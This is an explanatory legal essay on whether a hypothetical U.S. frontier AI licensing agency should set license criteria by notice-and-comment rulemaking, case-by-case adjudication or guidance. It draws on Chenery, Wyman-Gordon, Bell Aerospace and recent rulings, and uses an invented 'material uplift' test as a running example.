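# Rulemaking versus case-by-case adjudication for setting frontier AI license criteria

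## License criteria and the procedures that can set them

A U.S. federal agency that issues licenses usually works from a broadly worded statute. Congress told the broadcast regulator, for instance, to grant licenses that serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", and left the regulator to decide what that required of a radio station. An agency has to turn such language into license criteria, the specific tests an applicant must meet to get or keep a license. It can set them in advance by a general rule, develop them in decisions on individual applications, or state them in guidance that has no legal force. Administrative lawyers have argued about this choice since the 1940s. The same choice would arise at once if Congress decided to license frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

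As of December 2026, no federal statute licenses frontier AI, although one pending bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The executive branch runs a voluntary framework for examining models before release, which Conner calls "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). However, the executive order behind the framework, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly does not authorize a mandatory license. Any frontier AI licensing agency is therefore hypothetical for now.

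### The idea of a frontier AI license

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early and detailed case for considering a licensing regime for frontier AI. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting or noticing them, that a widely used model is hard to protect against misuse, and that capabilities spread quickly once a model is released. They proposed that regulators set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and have a way to enforce compliance. Licensing was one option for enforcement, covering the deployment of frontier models and possibly their development.

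"Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that this definition was too imprecise for regulatory use, and they did not specify what counts as "sufficiently dangerous." License criteria would have to define the covered models more precisely and set that threshold.

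Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes how a licensing regime might cover each stage of making a model, which are acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. A data center owner could need a license to host training runs, and a developer could need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Congress could instead require only a deployment license and make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. Smith expects the criteria to cover information security (whether a foreign state could steal the model), evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behavior), and monitoring after release.

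### Licenses and broad standards

The legal vocabulary comes from the U.S. Congress's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1946), or APA, which sets default procedures for federal agencies and for court review of their actions. As now codified at 5 U.S.C. § 551, the APA defines a "license" to include any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration or other form of permission. "Licensing" includes granting, denying, renewing, suspending, revoking or modifying a license, or attaching conditions to it. The label that Congress chooses therefore matters little. If a developer needs an agency's "pre-release clearance", that clearance is a license. If the agency later decides that the model can stay on the market only if the developer restricts who can use it, that decision is licensing.

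*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the usual reasons for Congress to leave the criteria to an agency: passing a statute is slow and gives opponents many chances to block it, while an agency can build technical expertise and amend its regulations more easily. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how detail written into a statute can be hard to change. Its final version covered models that exceeded both a threshold of computing power and a training cost of $100 million. A state agency could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the cost figure, even if falling prices had let developers train very powerful models for less.

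A bill can define a harm precisely but leave open how much mitigation is acceptable. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, defined catastrophic risk partly by numerical thresholds: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The same text referred to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which those thresholds don't determine.

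If Congress lets an agency set license criteria, the Constitution requires it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts apply this requirement leniently, and the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. Ambiguity in the statute is a more practical worry, because since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* therefore recommends that Congress expressly authorize the agency to define any terms Congress wants it to define. The agency's criteria would be easier to defend in court if a licensing statute required "adequate safeguards" and told the agency to specify what makes them adequate than if it used the phrase and left the agency's role to be inferred.

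### One criterion written three ways

Suppose Congress passes such a statute, and the agency is worried about attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. It decides that a model that gives "material uplift" to these attacks, meaning that it significantly increases what an attacker can accomplish, cannot get a license until its developer adds further safeguards. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how large an increase counts as material.

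The agency could settle it by a rule with a numerical test (the figures here are invented):

> A model gives material uplift if, in the agency's standard exercise, teams using the model break into the simulated control network at least 20 percentage points more often than teams without it.

Suppose 5 of 50 teams succeed without the model (10%) and 16 of another 50 succeed with it (32%). The gap is 22 points, so the developer must add safeguards. Had 14 teams succeeded with the model, the gap would have been 18 points and the model would have passed, even if observers found those 14 attacks alarming.

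Or the agency could publish no test and decide the matter when a developer, Applicant A, asks for a license:

> Applicant A's model gives material uplift. In testing, it found a previously unknown flaw in software that controls water pumps and wrote attack code that testers with no security training could run. The agency denies the license unless Applicant A verifies users' identities and blocks requests of this kind.

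This finding binds Applicant A. Applicant B, whose model is nearly ready, can only use it to guess how the agency will judge B's model. The finding doesn't make clear whether the agency objected mainly to the model finding an unknown flaw or to novices being able to exploit it. If B's model finds such flaws but only experts can use the results, B doesn't know whether the agency would license it.

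A guidance document might use the same number as the rule:

> Agency staff will generally treat a gap of 20 percentage points in the standard exercise as a sign of material uplift. Applicants may offer other evidence, and the agency may reach a different conclusion in a particular case.

A developer whose model shows a gap of 22 points has been warned but has not broken any legal requirement. To refuse the license, the agency must still use evidence about that model to show that its safeguards are inadequate under the statute. A gap of 18 points does not entitle a developer to a license either.

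### Rules, orders and guidance under the APA

The APA defines a "rule" as an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. "Rule making" is the process of making, amending or repealing one. An "order" is the agency's final disposition of any matter "other than rule making but including licensing", and "adjudication" is the process that leads to an order.

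The distinction between rulemaking and adjudication usually matches the one between general statements and individual decisions, but a rule can also have "particular" applicability. An agency that sets one company's future rates, for example, is making a rule. Future effect does not separate the categories cleanly either, since a license also governs what its holder may do from now on. Congress settled the point for licenses in the 1946 Act, which defined an order with the words "but including licensing." The decision on Applicant A's model is therefore an order, even if the agency resolves a large question of AI policy in making it. Adjudication does not have to look like a trial, so unless some other law requires a hearing, it can be a staff review of documents that ends in a letter granting or refusing the license.

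Guidance is harder to classify because section 551 does not define it. A document that explains how an agency reads "material uplift" is a "rule" in the Act's broad sense, because it interprets law or policy. But Congress exempted "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from notice and comment, the procedure in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a reasoned final text. Because guidance skips this procedure, the agency cannot enforce it as law. Rules that do have the force of law are called legislative rules. As Van Arsdale and Frazier explain in *Defining “Frontier AI”* (2023), an agency that wants a legally binding definition must by default go through the APA's rulemaking process.

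### Precision and procedure

The word "rule" causes a further confusion. Legal theorists contrast rules with standards: a speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. That contrast concerns how precise a norm is. The APA's "rule" is the product of a procedure, and an agency can use that procedure to adopt something as loose as "drive reasonably". People who object to "rules for AI" sometimes mean that fixed numbers will age badly and sometimes mean that notice and comment is slow. These are different complaints and they call for different remedies. The "material uplift" criterion can take either form under any of the three instruments:

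| Instrument | Precise version | Open-ended version |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative rule | A gap of 20 points is material uplift | Uplift is material if it substantially exceeds what public sources offer an attacker |
| Order | In Applicant A's case the agency adopts the 20-point line and explains why | The agency finds material uplift on all the evidence about Applicant A's model |
| Guidance document | Staff will generally treat a gap of 20 points as a sign of material uplift | Staff will weigh the attackers' skill, the time saved and the likely damage |

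Existing measures mix the two as well. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting duties, not licenses, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order defined the models it covered in two ways. The broad definition was based on "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". The other, a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, covered general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold case by case.

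*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that training compute is easy to measure and that a developer can estimate it before training starts. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and better algorithms can give models below a compute threshold dangerous capabilities. A capability test such as the 20-point gap measures the danger more directly, but it is harder to design well. Nobody can run it until the model exists, which makes it a poor criterion for a license to begin training.

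Numerical criteria do become outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete, leaving the controls ineffective at best for several years. Export rules of this sort have generally been exempt from notice and comment, so that procedure can hardly have caused the problem. The agency had picked a quantity that was changing fast. It would have had the same problem if it had announced the number in an order or a guidance document, though the choice of procedure does affect how quickly an agency can correct a bad number.

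### Court review and the stakes of the choice

Whichever way the agency makes a binding criterion, an applicant who loses can usually ask a court to set the result aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the APA. The judges check whether the agency considered the relevant matters, relied on evidence that supports its conclusion, and explained how it got from the evidence to the choice. They don't decide whether they would have chosen 20 points themselves, so a well-explained criterion can survive even if it is debatable. They can also set aside a sensible criterion because the agency gave poor reasons for it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the leading case, the Supreme Court set aside the government's repeal of a car safety requirement largely because the agency had not considered an obvious alternative, keeping a requirement for airbags. For the 20-point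 rule, a court would want to know why the agency thought the simulated network resembled real ones and how it responded to serious objections to the figure. For the order against Applicant A, it would check whether the test results support the finding about novices.

The choice of procedure affects how soon the agency can set a criterion and how much warning developers get before they spend money on a model. It also affects whether the agency treats similar applicants alike, whether anyone besides the applicant has a say, and how likely the criterion is to survive a court challenge. Congress can dictate the procedure in the licensing statute. If it doesn't, the Supreme Court's decisions in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) and *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974) leave the choice mostly to the agency.

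## Why US law usually lets an agency choose its procedure

Many regulatory statutes let an agency make rules and decide individual cases, but don't specify which method it should use to fill in a vague standard. The law on that choice comes mainly from three disputes that reached the Supreme Court between 1943 and 1974, one over the stock of a utility company and two over union elections. The stock dispute is the closest to licensing because it concerned a request for a federal agency's approval.

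### The Chenery cases

The Federal Water Service Corporation was a holding company that controlled utilities in several states. Under a 1935 statute, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to decide whether the company's plan to reorganize was "fair and equitable". While the SEC considered a series of plans, the company's managers bought preferred stock on the open market. The fourth plan would have converted these shares into more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The managers admitted they wanted to protect their interest in the new company. They had committed no fraud and concealed nothing, and no statute or regulation forbade the purchases.

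The SEC approved a plan only after the company amended it so that the managers had to surrender the stock for roughly what they had paid. It reasoned that earlier court decisions made managers fiduciaries, people who owe a duty of loyalty to others, and that fiduciaries could not trade in the company's stock during a reorganization. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that those decisions did not bar such trading. The SEC might have reached the same result by using its own judgment under the statute, but it had not claimed to do so. The Supreme Court later summarized this ruling, now known as *Chenery I*, as requiring courts to judge an agency's decision "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency".

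The managers then asked the SEC to approve an amendment giving them the same treatment as other stockholders. The SEC refused in February 1945, giving new reasons. It said that managers who buy stock during a reorganization have a motive to keep its price low, and that they control the accounts, the dividends and the content of the plans. It added that acting in good faith did not settle the matter, because nobody could realistically prove that such purchases had done no harm. The managers replied that the SEC could ban the practice for the future by a general rule, but had to approve their request because no such rule existed.

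In 1947 the Court upheld the SEC in *Chenery II*. Justice Frank Murphy began with the SEC's duty to answer the request in front of it. If the SEC believed the amendment failed the statutory test, it could not approve the amendment merely because no rule covered the point.

Murphy accepted that agencies should fill the gaps in a statute by rule "as much as possible", since unlike courts they can make law for the future. But he gave three reasons why an agency must also be able to proceed case by case. It may meet a problem that it could not reasonably foresee. It may have too little experience to turn a tentative judgment into a fixed rule. Or the problem may be so specialized and varied that no general rule could cover it. The choice therefore "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". The managers had learned of the standard only after buying their stock, but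 Murphy noted that every case of first impression has some retroactive effect. A court must weigh that effect against the harm of defeating the statute.

A new frontier AI agency could probably invoke all three reasons in its first year. In the invented order against Applicant A, the model found an unknown flaw in water-pump software and wrote attack code that novices could run. The agency might not have foreseen that combination, and it might have run its standard exercise too few times to defend a 20-point threshold. The safeguards that suit a model running on the developer's own servers may also be useless for one that anybody can download. *Chenery II* would still let the agency decide the application without first making a rule.

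*Chenery I* would limit how the agency could defend the decision. Suppose the order rests only on the finding about novices, but the test records show that the testers had security training. The government's lawyers could not defend the order in court by arguing that finding the flaw was reason enough to refuse the license. The case would have to go back to the agency, which could then refuse the license again on that ground.

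Justice Robert Jackson, joined by Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissented from *Chenery II* and accused the majority of approving "administrative authoritarianism". The majority had deferred to the SEC's accumulated experience while conceding that the SEC had never faced this problem. Jackson also objected that the SEC still declined to set any general standard. The SEC had said that special treatment might be inappropriate for incidental purchases, so managers at the next company still could not tell whether they could buy. Applicant B would have the same complaint if the agency refused A's license "on all the evidence" without stating a general standard.

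### A rule announced in someone else's case

The next dispute raised the opposite problem, an order that announced a general requirement without applying it to the parties. In *Excelsior Underwear* (1966), unions had lost elections at two companies that refused to give them a list of eligible voters. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which runs union elections, invited selected employer groups and unions to comment, then announced that employers must supply voters' names and addresses within seven days after an election is ordered or agreed to. The requirement would apply only to elections ordered or agreed to more than 30 days after the decision, so it did not cover the elections already held at the two companies.

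The Board later ordered an election at a company called Wyman-Gordon and told it to supply a list, citing *Excelsior*. The company refused, and the unions lost. The company refused again before a second election, and the Board went to court. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969) the Supreme Court ruled for the Board, but no opinion had a majority:

| Opinion | Justices | Was *Excelsior* a proper way to adopt the requirement? | Did Wyman-Gordon have to supply the list? |
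|---|---|---|---|
| Fortas | 4 | No | Yes |
| Black | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Douglas and Harlan, dissenting separately | 2 | No | No |

Six justices therefore disapproved of the Board's procedure, but seven upheld its order. Justice Abe Fortas wrote that the Board had made a rule without the public notice and participation that the APA requires. Agencies may announce policies in the cases they decide, and those decisions can serve as precedents, but they do not bind the public as a rule would. Wyman-Gordon had to supply the list because the Board had specifically ordered the company to do so.

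Justice Hugo Black saw nothing wrong with *Excelsior*. The Board had to explain why it was leaving the two elections in place, and it said the employers had fairly relied on its past practice. He warned that Fortas's approach would push agencies into applying new standards retroactively just to keep them valid. Justice John Harlan worried instead that if an agency can announce an improper rule and then enforce it through one order after another, companies will obey the rule and the APA's requirements will mean very little.

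A licensing agency could easily repeat the *Excelsior* mistake. Suppose it grants Applicant A's license and announces in the same decision that, starting next January, it will refuse any model that shows a gap of 20 points or more until the developer adds safeguards. Under Fortas's reasoning, that announcement does not bind Applicant B, but the agency may still use the 20-point line when it decides B's application. It would be unwise to do so without hearing B's objections. Fortas declined to send Wyman-Gordon's case back because he thought the outcome was certain, but the right figure for material uplift is much more open to argument than whether unions should get a list of voters.

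### Bell Aerospace and a change of policy

The issue in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974) was whether an agency can reverse its own settled position without making a rule. A union wanted to represent 25 buyers in the purchasing department of an aerospace plant. In many earlier decisions, the Board had excluded buyers from bargaining units because it regarded them as part of management. This time it ordered an election, the union won, and the company refused to bargain. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that the labor statute did not protect managers. It added that if the Board now wanted to treat buyers as ordinary employees, it would have to make a rule.

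The Supreme Court agreed about managers, five to four, and sent the case back for the Board to decide whether these buyers were managers. The justices unanimously sided with the Board on procedure. American companies employed perhaps hundreds of thousands of buyers, whose duties varied so much that a general standard would have been of little use. Rulemaking would have let the Board hear from the rest of industry and labor, but the Board could reasonably decide that it would learn enough from the company and its buyers. The Court treated *Chenery II* as a guide even though that case had not involved the APA's rulemaking section.

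The Court said, however, that relying on adjudication might sometimes be an abuse of discretion, and it mentioned several factors that were missing from this case. Nobody had shown that companies had relied on the old decisions so heavily that a reversal would seriously harm them. The Board was not imposing a new liability for things people had done in good faith, relying on its statements, and the case involved no fines or damages.

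These reservations would help a developer more against a penalty than against a refusal. Suppose the agency has licensed five models that only experts could use to carry out attacks, and then refuses B's model on similar facts. Because B never held a license, it would need to prove that it relied heavily on the five decisions, perhaps by showing what it spent on training. If the agency instead fined a developer for a past release that the five decisions seemed to allow, the developer could also invoke the reservations about past conduct and fines.

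### Limits on the agency's choice

An agency can choose between two procedures only if its statute grants both. For example, according to Lawson and Postell's *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"* (2023), the Environmental Protection Agency can set pollution standards only by rule, while a federal commission that hears workplace-safety cases can impose sanctions only by order. Sometimes it is unclear whether a statute grants both. *Hybrid Rulemaking Procedures of the Federal Trade Commission*, a study from ACUS, a federal body that examines agency procedure, reports that it was uncertain for years whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could make binding rules about unfair business practices. An appeals court settled the question in the FTC's favor in 1973, in a case about posting octane ratings on gasoline pumps. If Congress told a frontier AI agency to "grant or deny" licenses and never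 mentioned rules, developers could similarly challenge the agency's power to issue the 20-point rule.

Congress can also require a rule. If the licensing statute says that the agency "shall by regulation define material uplift", the agency cannot define the term while deciding Applicant A's case. Some statutes go further and have no force until the agency issues a rule. *Chenery II Revisited* (Deacon 2024) cites a section of the securities laws that prohibits only what the SEC has prohibited by rule. Similarly, if a licensing statute required "such safeguards as the agency prescribes by rule", the agency could not deny A a license for lacking a safeguard that no rule mentions.

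Once an agency has made a rule, it has to follow it. Suppose the 20-point test is in force and A's model shows a gap of 18 points, but the agency still finds the attacks alarming and wants to refuse the license. Deacon argues that a court should read the rule to see whether it leaves room for other grounds. If the rule makes the exercise the only test of material uplift, the agency cannot add a second test in A's case and must amend the rule. If the exercise is only one way of showing material uplift, the agency can also consider the attacks themselves.

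Courts have occasionally gone beyond these limits and required a rule even though the statute didn't. The usual example is *Ford Motor Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1982), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Francis Ford, an Oregon car dealer, repossessed cars from customers who stopped paying. It credited them with the wholesale value, charged them for overhead and lost profits as well as direct costs, then sold the cars at retail and kept the surplus. The FTC held that this was an unfair practice. The Ninth Circuit set the order aside, objecting that the new standard would "not apply just to Francis Ford". Carroll, in a case summary for law students with the same title, notes that the practice was standard in the industry and that the FTC had an open rulemaking on largely the same issues.

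According to a separate opinion in *Ford*, the decision could not be reconciled with a 1979 case in which the Ninth Circuit had rejected the argument that a generally applicable holding amounts to a rule. Gaynor and Hainline (1983), in *Administrative Law*, record that the court declined to rehear *Ford*, over one judge's dissent, and that the Supreme Court declined to take it. *Ford* therefore remained in force, but Deacon describes decisions of this kind as "few and far between".

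If the frontier AI agency refused A's license on the 20-point line while still reading comments on its proposed 20-point rule, A's lawyers would cite *Ford*. The agency would have a good answer, because the FTC chose to bring a case while its rulemaking was open, whereas a licensing agency doesn't choose when a developer applies.

### A 2026 ruling against the labor board

*Ford* seemed outdated until March 6, 2026, when a divided panel of the Sixth Circuit decided *Brown-Forman v. NLRB*. A union had lost an election, 45 votes to 14, at the distillery that makes Woodford Reserve bourbon. According to Rose Law Firm's *Brown-Forman Corp. v. NLRB*, the court agreed with the Board that the company had illegally given workers benefits to discourage them from unionizing, but it refused to enforce the Board's order that the company bargain with the union. The Board had based the order entirely on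 a standard it announced in a 2023 case about a company called Cemex.

Morgan Lewis, a law firm that filed a brief for employers' groups in the case, explains the court's main objection in *Sixth Circuit Rejects the NLRB's Cemex Bargaining Order Standard* (2026). The Board had found that an older test already justified a bargaining order against Cemex, so it did not need the new standard to decide the case. The court therefore treated the standard as a general rule that the Board should have made by rulemaking. It wrote that the Board may adopt through adjudication only policies "crafted to resolve the parties' particular dispute" (quoted in Barton's *6th Circuit Overturns 'Cemex' Standard, Finds That NLRB Exceeded Adjudicatory Authority*).

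Part of the Sixth Circuit's reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Chenery II*, the 1947 decision in which the Supreme Court praised the SEC for drawing on its accumulated experience. According to JD Supra's *NLRB's Aggressive Bargaining Order Framework Rejected by Sixth Circuit as Agency Overreach*, the Sixth Circuit was troubled that the Board had drawn on "decades of experience" across many cases instead of the facts in front of it.

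The result also resembles a ruling that the Supreme Court reversed. Bloomberg Government's *Court Skepticism Over NLRB Labor Policy Power Set to Spread* notes that an appeals court refused to enforce the *Excelsior* requirement in 1968, which led to *Wyman-Gordon*. The two cases can perhaps be distinguished. Fortas upheld the order against Wyman-Gordon because the requirement was plainly sound and reconsidering it would have changed nothing, while the *Cemex* standard was contested on its merits.

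In *Brown-Forman*, the Sixth Circuit became the first appeals court to reject the *Cemex* standard, according to Labor Relations Update's *On the Rocks* (2026), which expected the Board to keep applying the standard elsewhere for now. A licensing agency would still be wise to write its orders with the decision in mind. Suppose the agency refuses A's license because novices could run the attack code, says that this alone is enough, and adds that a gap of 20 points will count as material uplift from now on. If it later refuses B's license on the 20-point threshold alone, B could argue that the agency never needed the threshold to decide A's case. The agency would be safer if it applied the threshold to A, explained why A's result depended on it, and defended it again when B objected.

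### Whether Chenery II goes too far

Lawson and Postell would welcome a narrower doctrine. They argue that lawyers have read *Chenery II* too broadly. Only four justices signed the opinion, while one agreed only with the result, two dissented and two took no part. Justice Murphy, who wrote the opinion, also said that agencies should prefer rules where they can.

Their larger objection is constitutional. Congress can give an agency only powers that Congress itself has, and it can make law only by passing general statutes, not by deciding one person's case. The agency's executive power lets it apply existing law to a person but not make up the law it applies. So when an agency creates a new standard in a case and uses it to take away someone's life, liberty or property, it is using a power that nobody could have given it. Lawson and Postell also see a violation of due process, which in their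 view means that officials can seek to take these things only under existing law, with the courts making the final decision.

They acknowledge that this is far from current law and call the argument's chances in a modern court "quixotic at best". They ask courts to presume, where a statute is unclear, that Congress did not let the agency make law by order. Even that presumption would matter a great deal to a frontier AI agency. If Congress told it only to license models with "adequate safeguards", the agency could interpret those words in A's case, but A would argue that a numerical threshold for material uplift was new law and needed a rule.

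Deacon thinks that this kind of lawmaking is unavoidable. An agency has to decide the applications it receives, give reasons, and treat later cases the same way or explain why not. If the statute is vague, the agency's reasons for deciding one application will become a policy for every applicant whose model shares the relevant facts. The agency could avoid that only by giving no reasons or by ignoring its past decisions, and either would be worse for applicants. Deacon also notes that Congress had a draft stating a preference for rulemaking when it was developing the APA, and didn't adopt it.

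Deacon also doubts that courts could tell when an order is too general. In a 1984 case, an appeals court set aside a Federal Reserve decision against a type of bank account because the agency had discussed the accounts in general and not this bank's customers. He asks what the agency could have added if those customers were like every other bank's. A court that insists on narrower reasons may just encourage the agency to hide its real ones.

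Deacon would have courts check that the statute and existing rules allow the policy and that the agency has explained it properly, including any decision to apply it to the current applicant. Courts would reject a policy for being made without rulemaking only if the statute required rulemaking. He would also drop the restriction that six justices supported in *Wyman-Gordon*, so an agency could announce a standard in A's case without applying it to A, if it gave good reasons.

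Lawson and Postell's argument may not cover license applicants, because it requires a deprivation and they exclude claims for government benefits. A developer refused its first license seems to have lost nothing it had. But the managers in *Chenery* were also seeking approval, and Lawson and Postell treat their loss as a deprivation of property because they already owned the stock. A developer also owns its model already, and could have released it without permission before the licensing statute. The agency could reply that Congress itself took that freedom away through a general statute banning unlicensed releases. I don't think that reply is complete when the statute requires little more than "adequate safeguards" and the agency sets the specific criteria.

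 The objection has more force when the agency revokes a license on which a developer has built a business.

Deacon's defense works best for early applications. His example is a party that applies for a permit soon after Congress passes the statute, before the agency could have finished a rule. Making that party wait for the rule would not help it, since a developer cannot release its model in the meantime. The defense is less persuasive for an agency that has decided forty applications and still has no rule. Deacon accepts that rulemaking is often the better way to make policy. But he thinks courts are poorly placed to judge when an agency should have started writing a rule, because the record of one application shows little about how the agency used its staff and budget in earlier years.

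His approach also gives developers less warning than a rule would. A court can confirm that the agency properly explained its finding about novices, but A needed to know about that concern when it was designing its safeguards. Deacon partly answers this by arguing that, where liberty or property is at stake, due process entitles a party to know what standard it must meet, although the agency may wait until the proceeding to disclose it. That notice could help A more than it would have helped the managers in *Chenery*, who had already bought their stock, because A could still add identity checks and ask the agency to reconsider.

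## Setting criteria by notice-and-comment rule

Suppose the agency sets out to adopt the 20-point test for material uplift as a legislative rule instead of waiting for Applicant A. The APA itself requires fairly little, but courts, presidents and later statutes have added many requirements, and the agency now does much of the work before the public sees anything.

### From draft to proposal

The agency first needs evidence that 20 points is a sensible threshold. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a paper on the legal risks of restricting dangerous AI, warns that an agency has to do considerable research before the formal process begins, because a court may later ask what supports each criterion.

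The 22-point gap in the invented exercise came from groups of only 50 teams, so the margin of error is about 15 points either way, and the true gap could be anywhere from 7 to 37 points. To cut the margin to 5 points, the agency would need roughly 470 teams in each group. It could instead keep the small groups and defend a rough test as better than none, but it should choose now and record its reasons.

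The agency must also check that the statute authorizes what it wants to do. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would raise such a question, and they advise Congress to be explicit about the most important powers, such as restricting the release of model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters). An agency told to require "adequate safeguards" could probably define material uplift. But users can strip the safeguards out of downloadable models, and if the 20-point rule therefore amounted to a ban on those models, the agency's legal case would be weaker. Announcing the same policy in an order would not help, because the doubt is about whether the agency has the power to adopt it at all.

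The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. Under Executive Order 12866 of 1993, OIRA reviews significant rules, including those that raise novel legal or policy issues, before an agency publishes them. The review can take up to 90 days but can be extended. OIRA's review of a proposed limit on workplace silica dust began in 2011 and took about two and a half years. OIRA can also send a draft back to the agency.

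Until 2025, Congress could avoid OIRA review by having an independent commission write the rule. The president could remove the commission's members only for cause. Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 extended the review to such commissions, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026) report in *Federal Administrative Law*, a casebook update, that the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026) overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect commissioners from removal. The president could now replace the members of a commission that resisted OIRA's changes to the 20-point rule. Congress can still exempt a rule from the review, either expressly or by setting a deadline too short for it, according to Mark and Scher.

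Once OIRA clears the draft, the agency publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The APA lets an agency publish just the substance of a proposal or a description of the issues. But since *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules, has also required agencies to disclose the technical data behind a proposal so that people can criticize it.

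Full disclosure would be awkward here, because a complete description of the simulated network could help attackers, and a developer could train its model to do badly on that test. The agency might publish its method and results but withhold the network's configuration, and defend the omission by arguing that the APA doesn't mention data. Wildermuth (2026), in *The Brave New World of Administrative Law*, finds that the Supreme Court increasingly decides APA cases by the Act's text. The D.C. Circuit's requirement may therefore not last, but an agency would be unwise to risk its first criterion on that possibility.

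### Comments and the final rule

Anyone can comment on a proposed rule, usually for 30 to 60 days and sometimes for 180 days if the rule is complex. In a license proceeding, the agency would hear mainly from Applicant A, but in a rulemaking it can also hear from Applicant A's competitors, the water utilities that would suffer the attacks, and security researchers who have run similar exercises.

Agencies must respond to significant comments, as Hickman and colleagues write. If an agency fails to do so, a court can block the rule, as the Supreme Court did in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). Mark and Scher overstate this duty when they write that the agency must respond to all comments.

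The EPA proposed a single plan to stop pollution in 23 states from drifting into neighboring states. The agency chose the most cost-effective controls, stopping where further spending would achieve very little, and assumed that every state would take part. Commenters objected that some states might drop out and that the EPA would then have to redo its analysis. The EPA responded by adding a clause that kept the plan in force for whichever states remained. Courts soon removed 12 states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions the plan was meant to address.

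The Supreme Court voted five to four to block enforcement of the plan against the challengers while their case continued. Justice Neil Gorsuch accepted that the new clause showed the EPA knew about the concern, but wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation." The EPA had not said why the same controls would still be cost-effective if the plan covered fewer states. It published a fuller explanation after the justices heard the case, which was too late for the Court to consider.

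In dissent, Justice Amy Coney Barrett called this an underdeveloped theory. She thought the EPA's method did not appear to depend on the number of states, and she doubted that the comments had raised the point. The majority replied that commenters need only give the agency notice of an objection's substance. A cautious agency will therefore answer anything a judge might later read as an objection, which takes time.

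If statisticians point out the 15-point margin of error and the agency keeps the rule, replying that it "recognizes the limits of small samples," it repeats the EPA's mistake. It could instead explain that it accepts a test with many false alarms because wrongly demanding safeguards costs a developer some money, while wrongly licensing a model could leave a city without water. A court can review that reasoning, even if people disagree with it.

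The agency can also change the rule in response to comments, within limits. The final version must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that people could have anticipated the change and commented on it. If the agency asked in its proposal whether 20 points was the right figure, it could probably adopt 15, or require more teams. It could not replace the exercise with a limit on training compute, or add a duty to protect model weights from theft that was not in the proposal. Those changes would need a new proposal and comment period. The agency therefore has a reason to keep a test that the comments have shown to be poor, unless it proposed alternatives at the start.

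After a second OIRA review, again of up to 90 days, the agency publishes the final rule with its reasons. The APA generally requires 30 days before a rule takes effect. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires 60 days for a major rule, such as one with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more. The Act also lets Congress and the president cancel the rule by joint resolution, after which the agency could not adopt a substantially similar rule unless Congress passed a new law. They cannot use this procedure to cancel an order refusing Applicant A's license.

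### Challenges in court

A developer can challenge a licensing rule in court before it is refused a license. In *United States v. Storer Broadcasting* (1956), the Supreme Court let a broadcaster challenge a limit on station ownership as soon as the Federal Communications Commission adopted it, because the limit kept the company from sensibly planning its business. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run could make the same argument.

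If the developer wins, the court can usually vacate the rule, which would remove the 20-point test for the whole industry. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court stopped district courts from issuing injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need, but Hickman and colleagues note that the Court left open the separate power under the APA to "set aside" agency action. After losing the rule, the agency could still decide applications under the statute's general words, as *Chenery II* allows, unless the statute has no force without a rule.

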